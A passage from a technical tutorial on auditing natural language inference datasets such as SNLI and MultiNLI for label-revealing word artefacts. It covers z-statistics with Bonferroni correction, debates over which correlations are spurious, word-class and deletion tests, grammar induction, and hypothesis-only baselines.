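A z of 2.4 for "vacationing" is less convincing when an audit tests thousands of words than it would be if this were the only word tested. If 5,000 words had nothing to do with the label, a test at the 1% level would still flag about 50 of them.

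The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 5,000 words to at most 1%, each word is tested at a significance level of 0.01/5,000, or two in a million. This raises the one-sided threshold for z from 2.3 to about 4.6. Testing every word against all three labels takes 15,000 tests, which raises the threshold to about 4.8.

"Sleeping" passes easily. "Umbrella", the previous section's example of a word that appears only in contradictions by chance, fails because its six occurrences give z = 3.5. By the exact calculation, a word that appears under only one label needs 12 occurrences to pass.

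The correction is strict, so it misses some real artefacts. This is reasonable when the flagged words are the final result, but less so early in an audit, when someone will read examples of each word anyway and a few false alarms only take extra time to check.

### The words that give away labels in SNLI and MultiNLI

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by their smoothed PMI with each label. The top five for entailment were "outdoors", "least", "instrument", "outside" and "animal" in SNLI, and "some", "yes", "something", "sometimes" and "various" in MultiNLI. "Outdoors" and "outside" are typical of descriptions of personal photographs, so it makes sense that they drop out when the premises come from many genres, while words for vague quantities remain. Words associated with the neutral label in MultiNLI include "because", "popular" and "many", and negation is associated with contradiction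 in both datasets.

Poliak and colleagues published lists of give-away words for SNLI but not for MultiNLI. The table shows the four most frequent words from their list for each label, and the last column gives the z value calculated from their figures.

| Label | Word | Share under the label | Occurrences | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | instrument | 90% | 20 | 5.4 |
| Entailment | touching | 83% | 12 | 3.7 |
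| Entailment | least | 90% | 10 | 3.8 |
| Entailment | Humans | 88% | 8 | 3.3 |
| Neutral | tall | 93% | 44 | 8.4 |
| Neutral | competition | 88% | 24 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | because | 83% | 23 | 5.0 |
| Neutral | birthday | 85% | 20 | 4.9 |
| Contradiction | sleeping | 88% | 108 | 12.0 |
| Contradiction | driving | 81% | 53 | 7.4 |
| Contradiction | Nobody | 100% | 52 | 10.2 |
| Contradiction | alone | 90% | 50 | 8.5 |

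Three of the four entailment words fall short of 4.6, but their counts are too small to rule them out as artefacts, because the list evidently comes from one of SNLI's smaller portions. In the much larger training portion that Proebsting and Poliak examined, "Humans" occurs 128 times, 95% of them in entailments, and "least" occurs 78 times, 92% of them in entailments. Their z-statistics are about 15 and 11.

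Published shares do not always agree. Proebsting and Poliak give a share of 93% for "Nobody", which occurs 592 times in part of the training data. That implies about 40 exceptions, but Serrano and colleagues found 13 in all of the training data. At least one of these figures can't be a plain count, and smoothing might explain the difference.

A word can predict its label very well and still appear in few examples. Among Gururangan and colleagues' top five words for contradiction, the most common appears in 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions and 7.6% of MultiNLI's, and the rarest in only 0.1% of either. To see how much of a dataset such words cover together, Poliak and colleagues plotted how many sentences contain at least one word whose label share reaches a given cut-off. In SNLI, the number falls gradually as the cut-off rises above a third. In DPR, a two-label dataset about what pronouns refer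 to, it drops sharply just above one half, so few sentences contain a word that strongly predicts the label.

In NLI data written by language models, a single word can cover far more of a label's examples. "Swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, 92% of them in contradictions, enough to cover about a third of GPT-4's contradictions. In Mistral's hypotheses, the capitalised word "The" occurs 38,491 times, 81% of them in contradictions. It appears in roughly 70% of Mistral's contradictions, but a stop-word list would have removed it.

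Proebsting and Poliak also measured how few words a simple classifier needs to predict the label. They ranked words with a chi-squared test, which, like z, compares observed and expected counts, and gave the classifier only the top ten. It labelled more than 60% of the model-written hypotheses correctly, but with ten words from SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

### Why the z-statistic flags more words than PMI

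Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, computed z for every word in SNLI. They tested about 28,000 words at an overall error rate of 1%, which puts the threshold just under 5. Their plot has one dot per word, with the number of occurrences on the horizontal axis and the label share on the vertical. A curve marks the share at which a word becomes significant, and it falls towards one third as words get more common:

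| Occurrences | Share needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 34% |

A cut-off on PMI would be a horizontal line across the same plot. A line high enough to exclude rare words that are skewed by chance also excludes common words with a mild but reliable skew. Gardner and colleagues found many such common words, including "for" and "to", which had the two highest z values for neutral, and "there" and "near", which ranked first and fifth for entailment.

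These words fit the habits that Gururangan and colleagues inferred. "To" introduces a purpose, as in "to catch a stick", and "There are animals outdoors" was the entailed sentence in the instructions. Proebsting and Poliak do not list "there" among their give-aways for SNLI because they included only words with a share of at least 80%.

A token can have a high z because its skew is large or merely because its count is. In the invented dataset, "man" has a share of 34.4% and a z of 0.7. In a dataset 100 times as large with the same proportions, its z would be 7.1 and it would pass the test, although guessing contradiction from "man" would be no more useful than before. Serrano and colleagues left stop words out of their test for this reason. An audit should report the share beside z, so that readers can tell a heavily skewed word like "sleeping" from a slightly skewed one like "man".

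Gardner and colleagues explain how such skews arise with a simple model of a biased writer. In a task with two labels, sentences containing a certain word should fall under each label half the time. The writer favours one label for that word and thinks of sentences at random. If a sentence contains the word but belongs under the other label, the writer discards it with probability r and thinks of another. The writer therefore keeps all the sentences with the word under the favoured label but only a fraction 1 − r of those under the other, so the favoured label's share is 1/(2 − r). That share is 50% with no bias and about 53% when r is 0.1.

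They claim only that the outcome is similar, not that people write this way. But the model does show why collecting more data from the same process won't help. The share stays at 53% however many sentences the writer produces, while the standard error shrinks. With the threshold at 4.6, an auditor would need about 7,700 occurrences to detect that skew, so it would show up only in a large dataset. Gardner and colleagues saw this in SNLI, where a random 24% of the training data had far fewer significant words than the full set.

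The number of flagged words is therefore a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes. The average gap between words' label shares and an even split is less sensitive to size. Serrano and colleagues computed this gap for all words with at least 100 occurrences, counting premises and hypotheses together, and got 5.7 percentage points for SNLI and 2.2 for MultiNLI. Some of this is noise, since a word with 300 independent occurrences and no link to the label would typically differ from an even share by about two points.

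Researchers can also use the test while building a dataset. In *JAMP*, Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) built a Japanese NLI dataset about time by using a program to fill templates with nouns, verbs, dates and durations. They ran Gardner and colleagues' test as they went and changed the vocabulary or the templates when a word predicted a label. In the finished training set, only one word, a past-tense verb form, lay above the curve, and not by much. A substantial number of words lay above it in Temporal NLI, an earlier dataset by another group. Few crowd-written datasets could follow this example, because fixing a template is much easier than asking 2,500 people to rewrite their sentences.

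### Which correlations are spurious

The z-statistic shows only that a word and a label are correlated. Gardner and colleagues go further and claim that in a task requiring real understanding of language, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. They call such a task a competency problem and define it as one in which, for every word, p(label | word) is the same for all labels.

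Their main example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word is associated with positive reviews, but people also write "not amazing" or use it sarcastically, and a competent reader takes the rest of the sentence into account. They think the correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word in praise, whereas the meaning of a review comes from how its words combine. They accept that a system meant only to sort reviews should use the word, but they object to counting the system's success as evidence of understanding.

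One of their own results does not fit the claim well. They examined sentences in which a phrase could attach to a verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or to a noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", and treated each pair of verb and preposition as a feature. The pair "have" and "of" predicted the label, since the phrase almost always attached to the noun. In a footnote they say that this is not an artefact, because phrases with "of" hardly ever attach to "have" in English.

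Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the claim groups very different correlations together. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" doesn't change the label, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a complaint. A model that relies on "pizza" will therefore fail on reviews by people with other tastes.

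He then works out what it would take for no part of such a sentence to predict the label. In his toy grammar, a positive review either praises directly ("was delicious") or negates a criticism ("wasn't disappointing"), and a negative review either criticises directly or negates praise. If 90% of reviews of each kind are direct, 90% of the sentences with a word of praise are positive. For both the adjectives and the negations to be uninformative, half the reviews of each kind would have to use negation. People don't write that way, and a fuller grammar would add many more such conditions. So nearly every real dataset will contain word–label correlations, even if its writers had no odd habits.

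A word with a low z can still be relevant to the task. In a perfectly balanced set of reviews, "wasn't" would have a z of about zero, yet adding or removing it would reverse the label.

Eisenstein would focus on words that predict the label even though changing them would not change it. This rule works well for "pizza" and for the names in 20 Newsgroups, but badly for SNLI's best-known artefacts. Replacing "sleeping" with "standing" in a hypothesis about a man inspecting a uniform may well mean the pair is no longer a contradiction, so "sleeping" would not count as spurious. Eisenstein notes a similar problem with negation. Researchers became interested in spurious correlations in language partly because negation predicts contradiction, but neither his criterion nor Gardner and colleagues' gives a reason to treat "wasn't" differently from "delicious".

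*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes these cases using two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if something else replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. The name "Spielberg" in a film review scores low on both. "Not" in an NLI hypothesis often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. In the paper's example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise in which a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time". Removing "not" would change the label, but adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis won't usually make it a contradiction.

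Both scores depend on the rest of the example. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and in the hypothesis she angrily remarks "This will not work!", the anger already contradicts the premise, so "not" contributes nothing. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, and concede that this arguably makes every feature in language somewhat spurious.

A correlation between a token and a label can have two sources at once. "Not" goes with contradiction in NLI partly because negation changes what a sentence means, and partly because workers often used it when they had to write something false. "Nobody" can also affect the correct label, but it is an artefact because workers used it almost exclusively for one label. The z-statistic measures the two sources together and can't separate them, so an auditor also has to know how the dataset was made.

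Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, note that researchers use "spurious" to describe at least three things: a correlation that exists for no good reason, one that fails in new contexts, or, following Gardner and colleagues, any correlation between a single word and a label. They argue that the third definition is too narrow in one respect and too broad in another.

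Testing single words is too narrow because a pair of words can predict a label when neither word does on its own. For example, suppose a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Every word occurs once under each label, so every z is zero. A model can still get all four examples right by memorising the pairs, but it will then label "not very good" positive because it has learned that "very good" is positive. An audit should therefore run the same test on short phrases, with a higher threshold because there are many more phrases than words.

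It is too broad because some correlations reflect knowledge that a reader needs. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and an elephant is usually taller than a zebra. Writers leave such things unsaid, so a reader has to assume them unless the text indicates otherwise. If a dataset had as many unhappy recipients of gifts as happy ones, a model could not learn the usual case from it. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should be discouraged from learning.

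This second argument is weaker for NLI, where the premise is always given. Knowing that people like gifts helps a model decide whether one sentence follows from another, but it is no reason to expect entailment whenever "gift" appears. Serrano and colleagues studied only NLI and duplicate question detection because the claim about single words is relatively uncontroversial for those tasks. The claim is much harder to defend for film reviews.

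Even in NLI, the workers may not be to blame when a token strongly predicts a label. "Favorite" has one of the highest z-statistics for neutral in SNLI, and 88% of its 180 occurrences in Proebsting and Poliak's sample are neutral. Serrano and colleagues observe that a photo caption seldom reveals what anyone prefers, so a sentence about somebody's favourite toy will rarely follow from a caption or conflict with it. Careful workers would probably have produced much the same correlation. It would still mislead a model that later had to judge premises from diaries or interviews, where people do talk about what they like, so it makes sense to flag "favorite" in an audit.

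These definitions don't tell us whether a model will use a given correlation. Serrano and colleagues took the words with the highest z for each label and checked whether models were more accurate when those words appeared with their usual label than with another. The evidence of a difference was overwhelming for models trained on SNLI, but weak for three pretrained models fine-tuned on QNLI, a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question (p = 0.006, 0.02 and 0.05). However, a network trained on the same QNLI data without pretraining showed the difference very strongly. The correlations were the same for all four QNLI models, so a word's z-statistic could not have predicted which of them would rely on it.

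## Testing whether verbs or plural nouns as a class predict the label

The words that stand out in a cloud often share a part of speech. A contradiction cloud for SNLI contains many verbs, such as "sleeping", "eating" and "driving", while an entailment cloud contains plural nouns such as "people", "humans" and "animals". These few prominent words are weak evidence that verbs as a class predict contradiction or that plural nouns as a class predict entailment, because each class contains thousands of words.

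No published study appears to show that verbs or plural nouns as a class predict the label in SNLI or MultiNLI. The evidence is for particular words, and much of it suggests that their meaning matters more than their grammar.

### What the single words suggest

Different plural nouns are associated with different labels. In the part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak examined, "cats" occurs 199 times, 89% of them in contradictions. Serrano and colleagues list the 50 words with the highest z-statistics for each label, excluding stop words. "People" is near the top of the entailment list, and "parents" is on the neutral list. Verbs are also split across the lists, with "moving" under entailment, "competing" under neutral and "sleeping" under contradiction.

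By a rough count, eight of the 50 entailment words are plural nouns, while the contradiction list has only one, "cats". The plural form itself does not seem to be the clue, because five of the eight ("people", "humans", "animals", "objects" and "instruments") appear beside their own singulars, and "cats" appears beside "cat". A better explanation for the five pairs is that they are general terms, which workers used to make a caption less specific.

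Meaning also explains much of the pattern in the verbs. The contradiction list has about 18 verb forms and the entailment list about 10. The entailment verbs, such as "moving", "using" and "holding", describe many scenes, while the contradiction verbs, such as "swimming" and "driving", name activities that rule out most others. "Consuming" and "eating" are on different lists, although they can describe the same act.

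The habit of writing about sleep involves several word classes, since "sleeping" is usually a verb, "asleep" is an adjective and "nap" is often a noun. In Proebsting and Poliak's sample, 84% of the occurrences of "sleeping" and 83% of those of "asleep" are in contradictions. But lists of top words leave out thousands of weaker predictors that could together be associated with the same label, so someone would have to count the whole class to find out whether it predicts the label.

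### How a cloud can mislead about a word class

One frequent word can make its whole class seem to predict the label. In GPT-4's version of SNLI, for example, "swimming in a pool" is so common among the contradictions that "-ing" verbs in general could seem to predict contradiction.

Length can have a similar effect. Suppose one token in 20 is a plural noun, whatever the label. A 7-token sentence then has a 30% chance of containing at least one, and a 9-token sentence has 37%. Gururangan and colleagues found that neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be longer than entailed ones, so the neutral ones should contain a plural noun more often even if no worker favoured plurals. Length therefore can't explain a link between plural nouns and entailment in SNLI, though it could hide one.

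Sentence templates are a more likely explanation there. The workers' instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the example of an entailed sentence. It needs a plural noun after "there are" and has no action verb. Workers who copied its form would have added plural nouns to the entailed sentences and kept action verbs out, producing both patterns. In a sample of SNLI, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, found 1,725 pairs whose hypothesis introduced "there is" or "there are", and 63% were entailments.

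Topic matters more in datasets that draw on different sources for different labels. If most of the negative reviews in a collection were about hotels and most of the positive ones about films, plural nouns such as "rooms", "towels" and "sheets" would fill the negative word cloud. SNLI largely avoids this problem because annotators wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption.

### Counting examples by word class

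An audit can separate most of these explanations with simple counts:

1. Run a part-of-speech tagger that distinguishes singular from plural nouns and one verb form from another. The Penn Treebank tags, a common set for English, do both. Simpler "universal" tags put all common nouns in one class.
2. Decide what to count before looking at the labels. Nearly every SNLI hypothesis contains a verb, if only "is", so "contains a verb" can hardly separate the labels. "Contains an -ing verb" might.
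3. Count the examples under each label that contain the class, and test the difference.
4. Take the word with the strongest link to a label out of the class, count again, and repeat with the next few words.
5. Compare examples of the same length, for instance by sampling equally many from each label at each token count.
6. Read some of the examples, both to find templates and to catch the tagger's mistakes.

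An invented dataset has 1,000 hypotheses under each label. Plural nouns occur in 420 entailed, 300 neutral and 280 contradictory hypotheses. If plural nouns had nothing to do with the label, we would expect about 333 hypotheses with them under each. The chi-squared statistic squares the gap between each observed and expected count, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results, including those for hypotheses without plural nouns. Here it is 51.6. With three labels the test has two degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a value at least this large about six times in a trillion.

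The auditor then finds that "people" is the only plural noun in 200 of these hypotheses, and that 130 of the 200 are entailed:

| Hypotheses containing | Entailed | Neutral | Contradictory | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any plural noun | 420 | 300 | 280 | 51.6 |
| "people" as the only plural noun | 130 | 40 | 30 | |
| a plural noun other than "people" | 290 | 260 | 250 | 4.4 |

Without "people", the statistic falls to 4.4, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The gap between the share of entailed hypotheses with a plural noun and the average share for the other two labels shrinks from 13 percentage points to 3.5, so by this count most of the apparent class effect came from that one word.

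The p-value of 0.11 doesn't mean that the remaining plural nouns are uninformative. Chi-squared, like z, grows with the size of the dataset, so the auditor should report the 3.5-point gap alongside the test result.

The result also depends on how the auditor removes the word. The recount keeps the 200 hypotheses and treats them as having no plural noun, as if the workers had written "a person" instead. Discarding them instead leaves 870 entailed, 960 neutral and 970 contradictory hypotheses, of which 33%, 27% and 26% contain a plural noun. The gap is then about 7 points, chi-squared is 14.4 and p is about 0.0007. Both methods are defensible, so an auditor should report both. Under either method, "people" accounts for at least about half the gap, but the two lead to different conclusions about whether chance could explain the rest.

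Removing the strongest word from almost any group would weaken the group's link to the label, so it helps to do the same with a comparison group, such as by removing "person" from the singular nouns. A more direct test of grammatical number compares the singular and plural forms of each noun. If the plural itself signals entailment, "dogs", "cars" and "trees" should have consistently higher entailment shares than "dog", "car" and "tree". This test counts each noun once, so "people" can't dominate the result.

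The ordinary chi-squared test also treats every hypothesis as independent. In SNLI, three hypotheses share each premise, so a caption about two women will often lead to plural subjects under all three labels. Cochran's Q test compares the three hypotheses within each set, so it can usually detect smaller differences. It still doesn't account for the possibility that one worker wrote hundreds of the sentences.

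### The closest published evidence

In *GrASP*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues (2021) describe a program that searches for patterns more general than words. It gives every token several attributes, including its base form, part of speech, broader categories of meaning and positive or negative sentiment. It then combines the attributes that best separate two sets of texts. The researchers ran it on 10,000 entailed and 10,000 contradictory SNLI hypotheses and kept only patterns that were right at least 75% of the time.

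One of these patterns was a verb with negative sentiment, such as "attack", "stole", "lost" or "fell". It predicted contradiction with 75.7% precision, compared with 50% for random guessing, because the sample had no neutral sentences. Another was a person, a form of "be", a verb and the word "in", as in "man is lying in". Neither pattern shows that verbs as a class predict the label, because the first also depends on the verb's meaning and the second on the words around it. The program could not have found an effect of plural nouns from its standard part-of-speech attribute, which doesn't distinguish singular from plural, but an auditor can add a custom attribute that does.

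A different task provides better evidence that a word class can predict the label. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, studied a dataset in which workers read the first four sentences of a story and wrote one sensible ending and one incoherent one. They trained a simple classifier on the endings alone. Many of its features were sequences in which a part-of-speech tag replaced each noun, verb, adjective or adverb, so the classifier could learn from word classes without relying on the specific words.

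The "-ing" form and a common noun just before the full stop were among the five features most strongly associated with a wrong ending. Adjectives, and "to" followed by a verb, were associated with a right one. With only the word-and-tag sequences, the classifier identified 61.2% of the endings correctly, against 50% for guessing. The same worker wrote both endings for each story, so differences between writers can't easily explain the result. Length can't explain much either, since right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47.

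These results make it more plausible that verb forms could reveal a label in NLI. But Schwartz and colleagues did not remove the most common "-ing" verbs and test the rest, so a few words could be responsible here too. A feature's weight in such a classifier also depends on the other features.

### Deleting a whole word class

Another approach is to delete every noun or verb and see how much accuracy a model loses. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, did this with MultiNLI and BERT, which scored 83.7% on the original data. They deleted each class from the training data only, from the test data only, or from both:

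| Class deleted | Training data only | Test data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 80.7% | 69.8% | 73.4% |
| Verbs | 81.4% | 74.0% | 76.3% |
| Adverbs | 80.2% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 71.1% | 52.9% | 61.3% |

Models trained on MultiNLI data with the nouns removed did almost as well on normal sentences as the original model. Talman and colleagues find this surprising, since people can make little sense of the sentences without nouns. They suspect that artefacts remain in the other words, and suggest that BERT's pretraining may also have helped, because it included filling in missing words.

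Deleting adverbs from the training data did slightly more harm than deleting nouns, although nouns are 4.5 times as common. The part-of-speech tags class "not" and "never" as adverbs, so a few negation words may account for much of the harm. As with "people" in the invented dataset, the figure for a whole class could largely reflect a few words.

They then repeated the test-data deletions on ANLI, an NLI dataset whose writers tried to make a model give the wrong label. On its first part, removing nouns lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 43.7%, and removing verbs lowered it to 54.6%. Since guessing would give about 33%, deleting the nouns removed roughly three-quarters of the model's accuracy above chance, compared with 28% for MultiNLI. The researchers take this as a sign that ANLI contains fewer artefacts.

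That may be right, but the comparison is uneven. They used a larger model, RoBERTa-large, for ANLI, and ANLI's premises are much longer. Deleting the nouns removed about 24 words from each premise in that part of ANLI but only five or six from each MultiNLI premise, so the ANLI model also lost far more legitimate information about the text.

The same group extended the test to eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests, in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022). They used RoBERTa-base, a pretrained model similar to BERT. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for CoLA and STS-B, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.

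| Task | Original | No nouns in test data | No nouns in either | No verbs in test data | No verbs in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence acceptable English?) | 64.1 | 17.8 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 20.2 |
| MultiNLI | 87.9 | 72.9 | 77.5 | 77.6 | 80.3 |
| MRPC (is it a paraphrase?) | 88.7 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 92.6 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 87.4 | 90.2 |
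| QQP (are the questions duplicates?) | 91.3 | 72.6 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 89.1 |
| RTE (does one text entail the other?) | 70.0 | 53.8 | 47.3 | 65.7 | 65.3 |
| SST-2 (is the film review positive?) | 94.6 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
| STS-B (how similar are the sentences?) | 90.1 | 56.1 | 63.5 | 85.5 | 86.2 |

CoLA is a special case because deleting a verb usually makes an acceptable sentence unacceptable, so the original label is no longer correct. In every other task, models' scores fell less without verbs than without nouns. This is evidence against models depending heavily on verbs, but the drop may also be smaller because there are fewer verbs to delete and they are easier to guess. When Talman and colleagues hid the first verb of each MRPC sentence, RoBERTa recovered it 66% of the time, compared with 34% for the first noun. When all the other verbs were missing too, it recovered the first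 verb 31% of the time, compared with 15% for the first noun when all the other nouns were missing.

Much of the loss on QNLI evidently came from testing the model on broken sentences when it had been trained on intact ones. In the table, accuracy fell by 22 points when nouns were removed from the test data alone, but by only 11 when they were removed from the training data too. The RTE result is suspect, because the model scored exactly 47.29% both when nouns were removed from the training data alone and when they were removed from both sets. That is worse than guessing between two labels, and the model probably gave every example the same answer.

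High accuracy after deletion can also come from legitimate evidence in the remaining words. In MRPC, 76% of the pairs that the model labelled correctly without nouns still contained words or phrases that paraphrased each other. The model labelled 761 film reviews correctly without nouns, and a list of emotional words gave the correct sentiment for about half of them. Without adjectives as well, the model still labelled 672 reviews correctly, about 77% of the test set, but the list gave the correct sentiment for only 19% of those. The model must have used some other clue for the rest, which may or may not have been an artefact.

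In one MultiNLI example from the 2021 experiments, removing the nouns left the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". BERT correctly labelled the pair a contradiction, as a careful reader might from "not all" and "every". It also correctly labelled "and Japanese have no between them" a contradiction, but it may have relied on the word "no". Both count as correct predictions without nouns, so accuracy after deletion doesn't show whether the model compared the two sentences or relied on a single word.

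A large drop is just as ambiguous, because deleting a word class removes evidence that people use for the task along with any artefact. *e-SNLI* is a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the words that explained each label. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) reports that verbs, nouns and adjectives make up a large share of the highlighted words.

Neither series of experiments tested plural nouns separately, because the researchers used universal tags and deleted all nouns together. An auditor could test the class by training one classifier on sentences with each plural noun replaced by the same placeholder, and another on sentences with the plural nouns deleted. The placeholder preserves the fact that a plural noun was there, but not which one it was. If the first classifier does no better than the second, the presence of plural nouns alone adds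 little to the prediction.

### Whether a model treats plurals as a class

Even if plural nouns as a class predicted the label, a model might learn separate facts about "people", "animals" and "humans" instead of a general rule. Research on grammar gives some idea of whether BERT can represent number apart from particular words. In English a singular subject takes a singular verb, so "the boy laughs" is correct and "the boy laugh" is not. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) hid the verb and checked whether BERT gave the correct form a higher probability.

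They tested nine sentence structures with three kinds of text: sensible sentences that earlier researchers had written, real sentences from Wikipedia, and grammatical nonsense such as "The window fails". Each set had 10,000 sentences, half singular and half plural, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. If BERT knew the rule independently of the words, it should do well on the nonsense too.

It did so for simple sentences. But when a phrase between the subject and the verb contained a noun of the opposite number, as in "The gift in the origins reflects", accuracy on nonsense sentences fell close to chance. BERT remained fairly accurate on sensible sentences with the same structures. It was often even more accurate on the Wikipedia sentences, which came from its training text, so Lasri and colleagues suspect that it had partly memorised common word sequences.

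They then replaced the word in one position at a time in the Wikipedia sentences, keeping the grammar intact. In sentences with an intervening noun, replacing the verb or the words just before it could lower accuracy considerably. Replacing the subject had little effect, even though the subject determines which verb form is correct. So BERT's choice depended partly on nearby words that should have been irrelevant.

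Most SNLI hypotheses are short and simple, like the sentences BERT did well on, so BERT might be able to learn a general rule about plural subjects. The rule would be less reliable in longer sentences. However, choosing a verb form is a different task from classifying a pair of sentences, and newer models may handle the nonsense better than BERT did. An auditor who suspects a rule about plurals should test it with rare plural nouns as well as "people".

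### Finding patterns longer than a word

Counting word classes ignores how words combine, and combinations often reveal more about the label. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports that a classifier using multi-word patterns predicted the label from the hypothesis much more accurately than one using single words. But listing all possible phrases soon becomes impractical, and phrases from the hypothesis alone can't show how they relate to the premise.

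Friedman and colleagues tested this with grammar induction, which learns a grammar from sentences whose structure is not labelled. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building sentences from smaller parts. One rule might combine a noun phrase with a verb phrase, and another might turn a noun phrase into "a man". Each rule has a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to make the observed sentences as likely as possible.

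For NLI, they used a synchronous grammar, which builds the premise and hypothesis together in one tree. Each leaf holds a pair of words, one from each sentence, such as "jumps/sits". If the hypothesis adds or drops a word, one side of the pair is empty.

They trained the grammar on 65,000 SNLI pairs without giving it the labels, then found the most probable tree for each pair. Every complete branch of a tree became a yes-or-no feature. They ranked these features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the branch is present reduces uncertainty about the label. Finally, they grouped the highest-ranking branches by the grammar symbol that produced them and by their most common label. Some of the resulting groups were:

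| Change from premise to hypothesis | Example | Pairs | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb replaced by an incompatible one | standing → sitting | 695 | contradiction (92.6%) |
| Subject replaced by an opposite | man → woman | 1,235 | contradiction (91.1%) |
| Verb copied | sitting → sitting | 1,326 | entailment (68.4%) |
| Prepositional phrase added | "on vacation" | 1,411 | neutral (71.4%) |

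The hypothesis contains a verb in both verb patterns, and it can be the same verb. For example, "sitting" goes with contradiction when the premise has "standing" and with entailment when the premise also has "sitting". So the relation between the premise's verb and the hypothesis's verb can predict the label even if the presence of a verb does not.

Whether these patterns are artefacts is debatable. Someone who is standing is not sitting, and a model should notice that. But incompatible verbs don't imply a contradiction when they describe different people or times. Friedman and colleagues found that, on validation pairs with incompatible verbs, BERT was right 99.4% of the time when the label was contradiction and 55.6% when it was not. This suggests that BERT had learned an over-simple rule, but probably only a dozen or so of the pairs were not contradictions, and these may also have been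 harder for other reasons.

The tree structure does seem to help. A simpler feature might match any pair with "man" anywhere in the premise and "human" anywhere in the hypothesis. That would include "A man is walking" with "A human is walking", but also "A man is feeding ducks" with "A man is feeding a human". When the researchers discarded the structure, the features matched more pairs but generally predicted the labels and BERT's errors less well.

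The method also works on single texts. In the IMDB film reviews, one grammar symbol produced the numerical ratings that Ebert and colleagues found with salience clouds, along with "my grade : d" and "my vote is eight". A list of short phrases would have shown these separately.

Its main drawback is the amount of computation needed to analyse sentence pairs, which grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling both lengths multiplies it by 64. Friedman and colleagues left out about a fifth of SNLI because the pairs were too long, and the premises in ANLI would be far harder to handle. Using a single tree for both sentences suits SNLI because many of its hypotheses are lightly edited captions, but it would fit poorly where the two sentences have very different structures. The grammar only numbers its symbols, so a person still has to read the examples and decide what each symbol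 means, for instance that symbol 78 stands for a change of verb.

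## Predicting the label from incomplete input

Counting words or word classes reveals only the patterns an auditor chooses to count, but a partial-input baseline doesn't require choosing patterns in advance. The auditor removes a part of the input that the task depends on, trains a classifier on the rest, and checks whether it can still predict the label. For NLI, the part removed is usually the premise. Since the label is supposed to depend on the premise, a classifier trained only on hypotheses should do no better than one that always predicts the most common label. If it does better, the hypotheses alone contain information about the labels.

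### How to run the test

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the basic procedure. The version below adds precautions about the split, the comparison and chance results.

1. Choose which part of the input to keep, such as the hypothesis, or the answer options without the question.
2. Split the data into training and test sets, with related examples on the same side.
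3. Cut every example in both sets down to the chosen part.
4. Train a new classifier on the cut-down training set.
5. Test it on the cut-down test set, and compare its accuracy with that of always giving the most common label.
6. Shuffle the labels and repeat. If the classifier still beats the comparison, the procedure itself is at fault.

Related examples split between the training and test sets can make a classifier's score too high or too low. SciTail, an NLI dataset made from school science questions, sometimes attaches the same hypothesis to several premises. If copies fall in both sets, the classifier can memorise the label and score too high. In TruthfulQA, each question has one true and one false answer. If the true answer to a question about chewing gum is in the training set and the false one is in the test set, a classifier that has linked "gum" with truth will get the false answer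 wrong and score too low. Namjoo and colleagues therefore kept both answers to a question in the same set.

A new classifier is needed because a model trained on complete examples was never given a hypothesis on its own. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a model's answers could reflect either what it learned about hypotheses or the effect of unfamiliar input. Talman and colleagues' models had the same problem when nouns were removed from the test data but not the training data.

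A clean dataset can look badly flawed if a model's accuracy on incomplete input isn't compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. On ADD-1, a small NLI dataset about adjectives, Poliak and colleagues got 85% accuracy from hypotheses alone because the model gave every test example the same label, which was correct for 85% of them. Similarly, Namjoo and colleagues report 75% on OpenBookQA because three of the four options for each question are wrong. They prefer AUC, which stays at 0.5 for a classifier that gives every example the same score, however common one label is.

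### Hypothesis-only models in NLI

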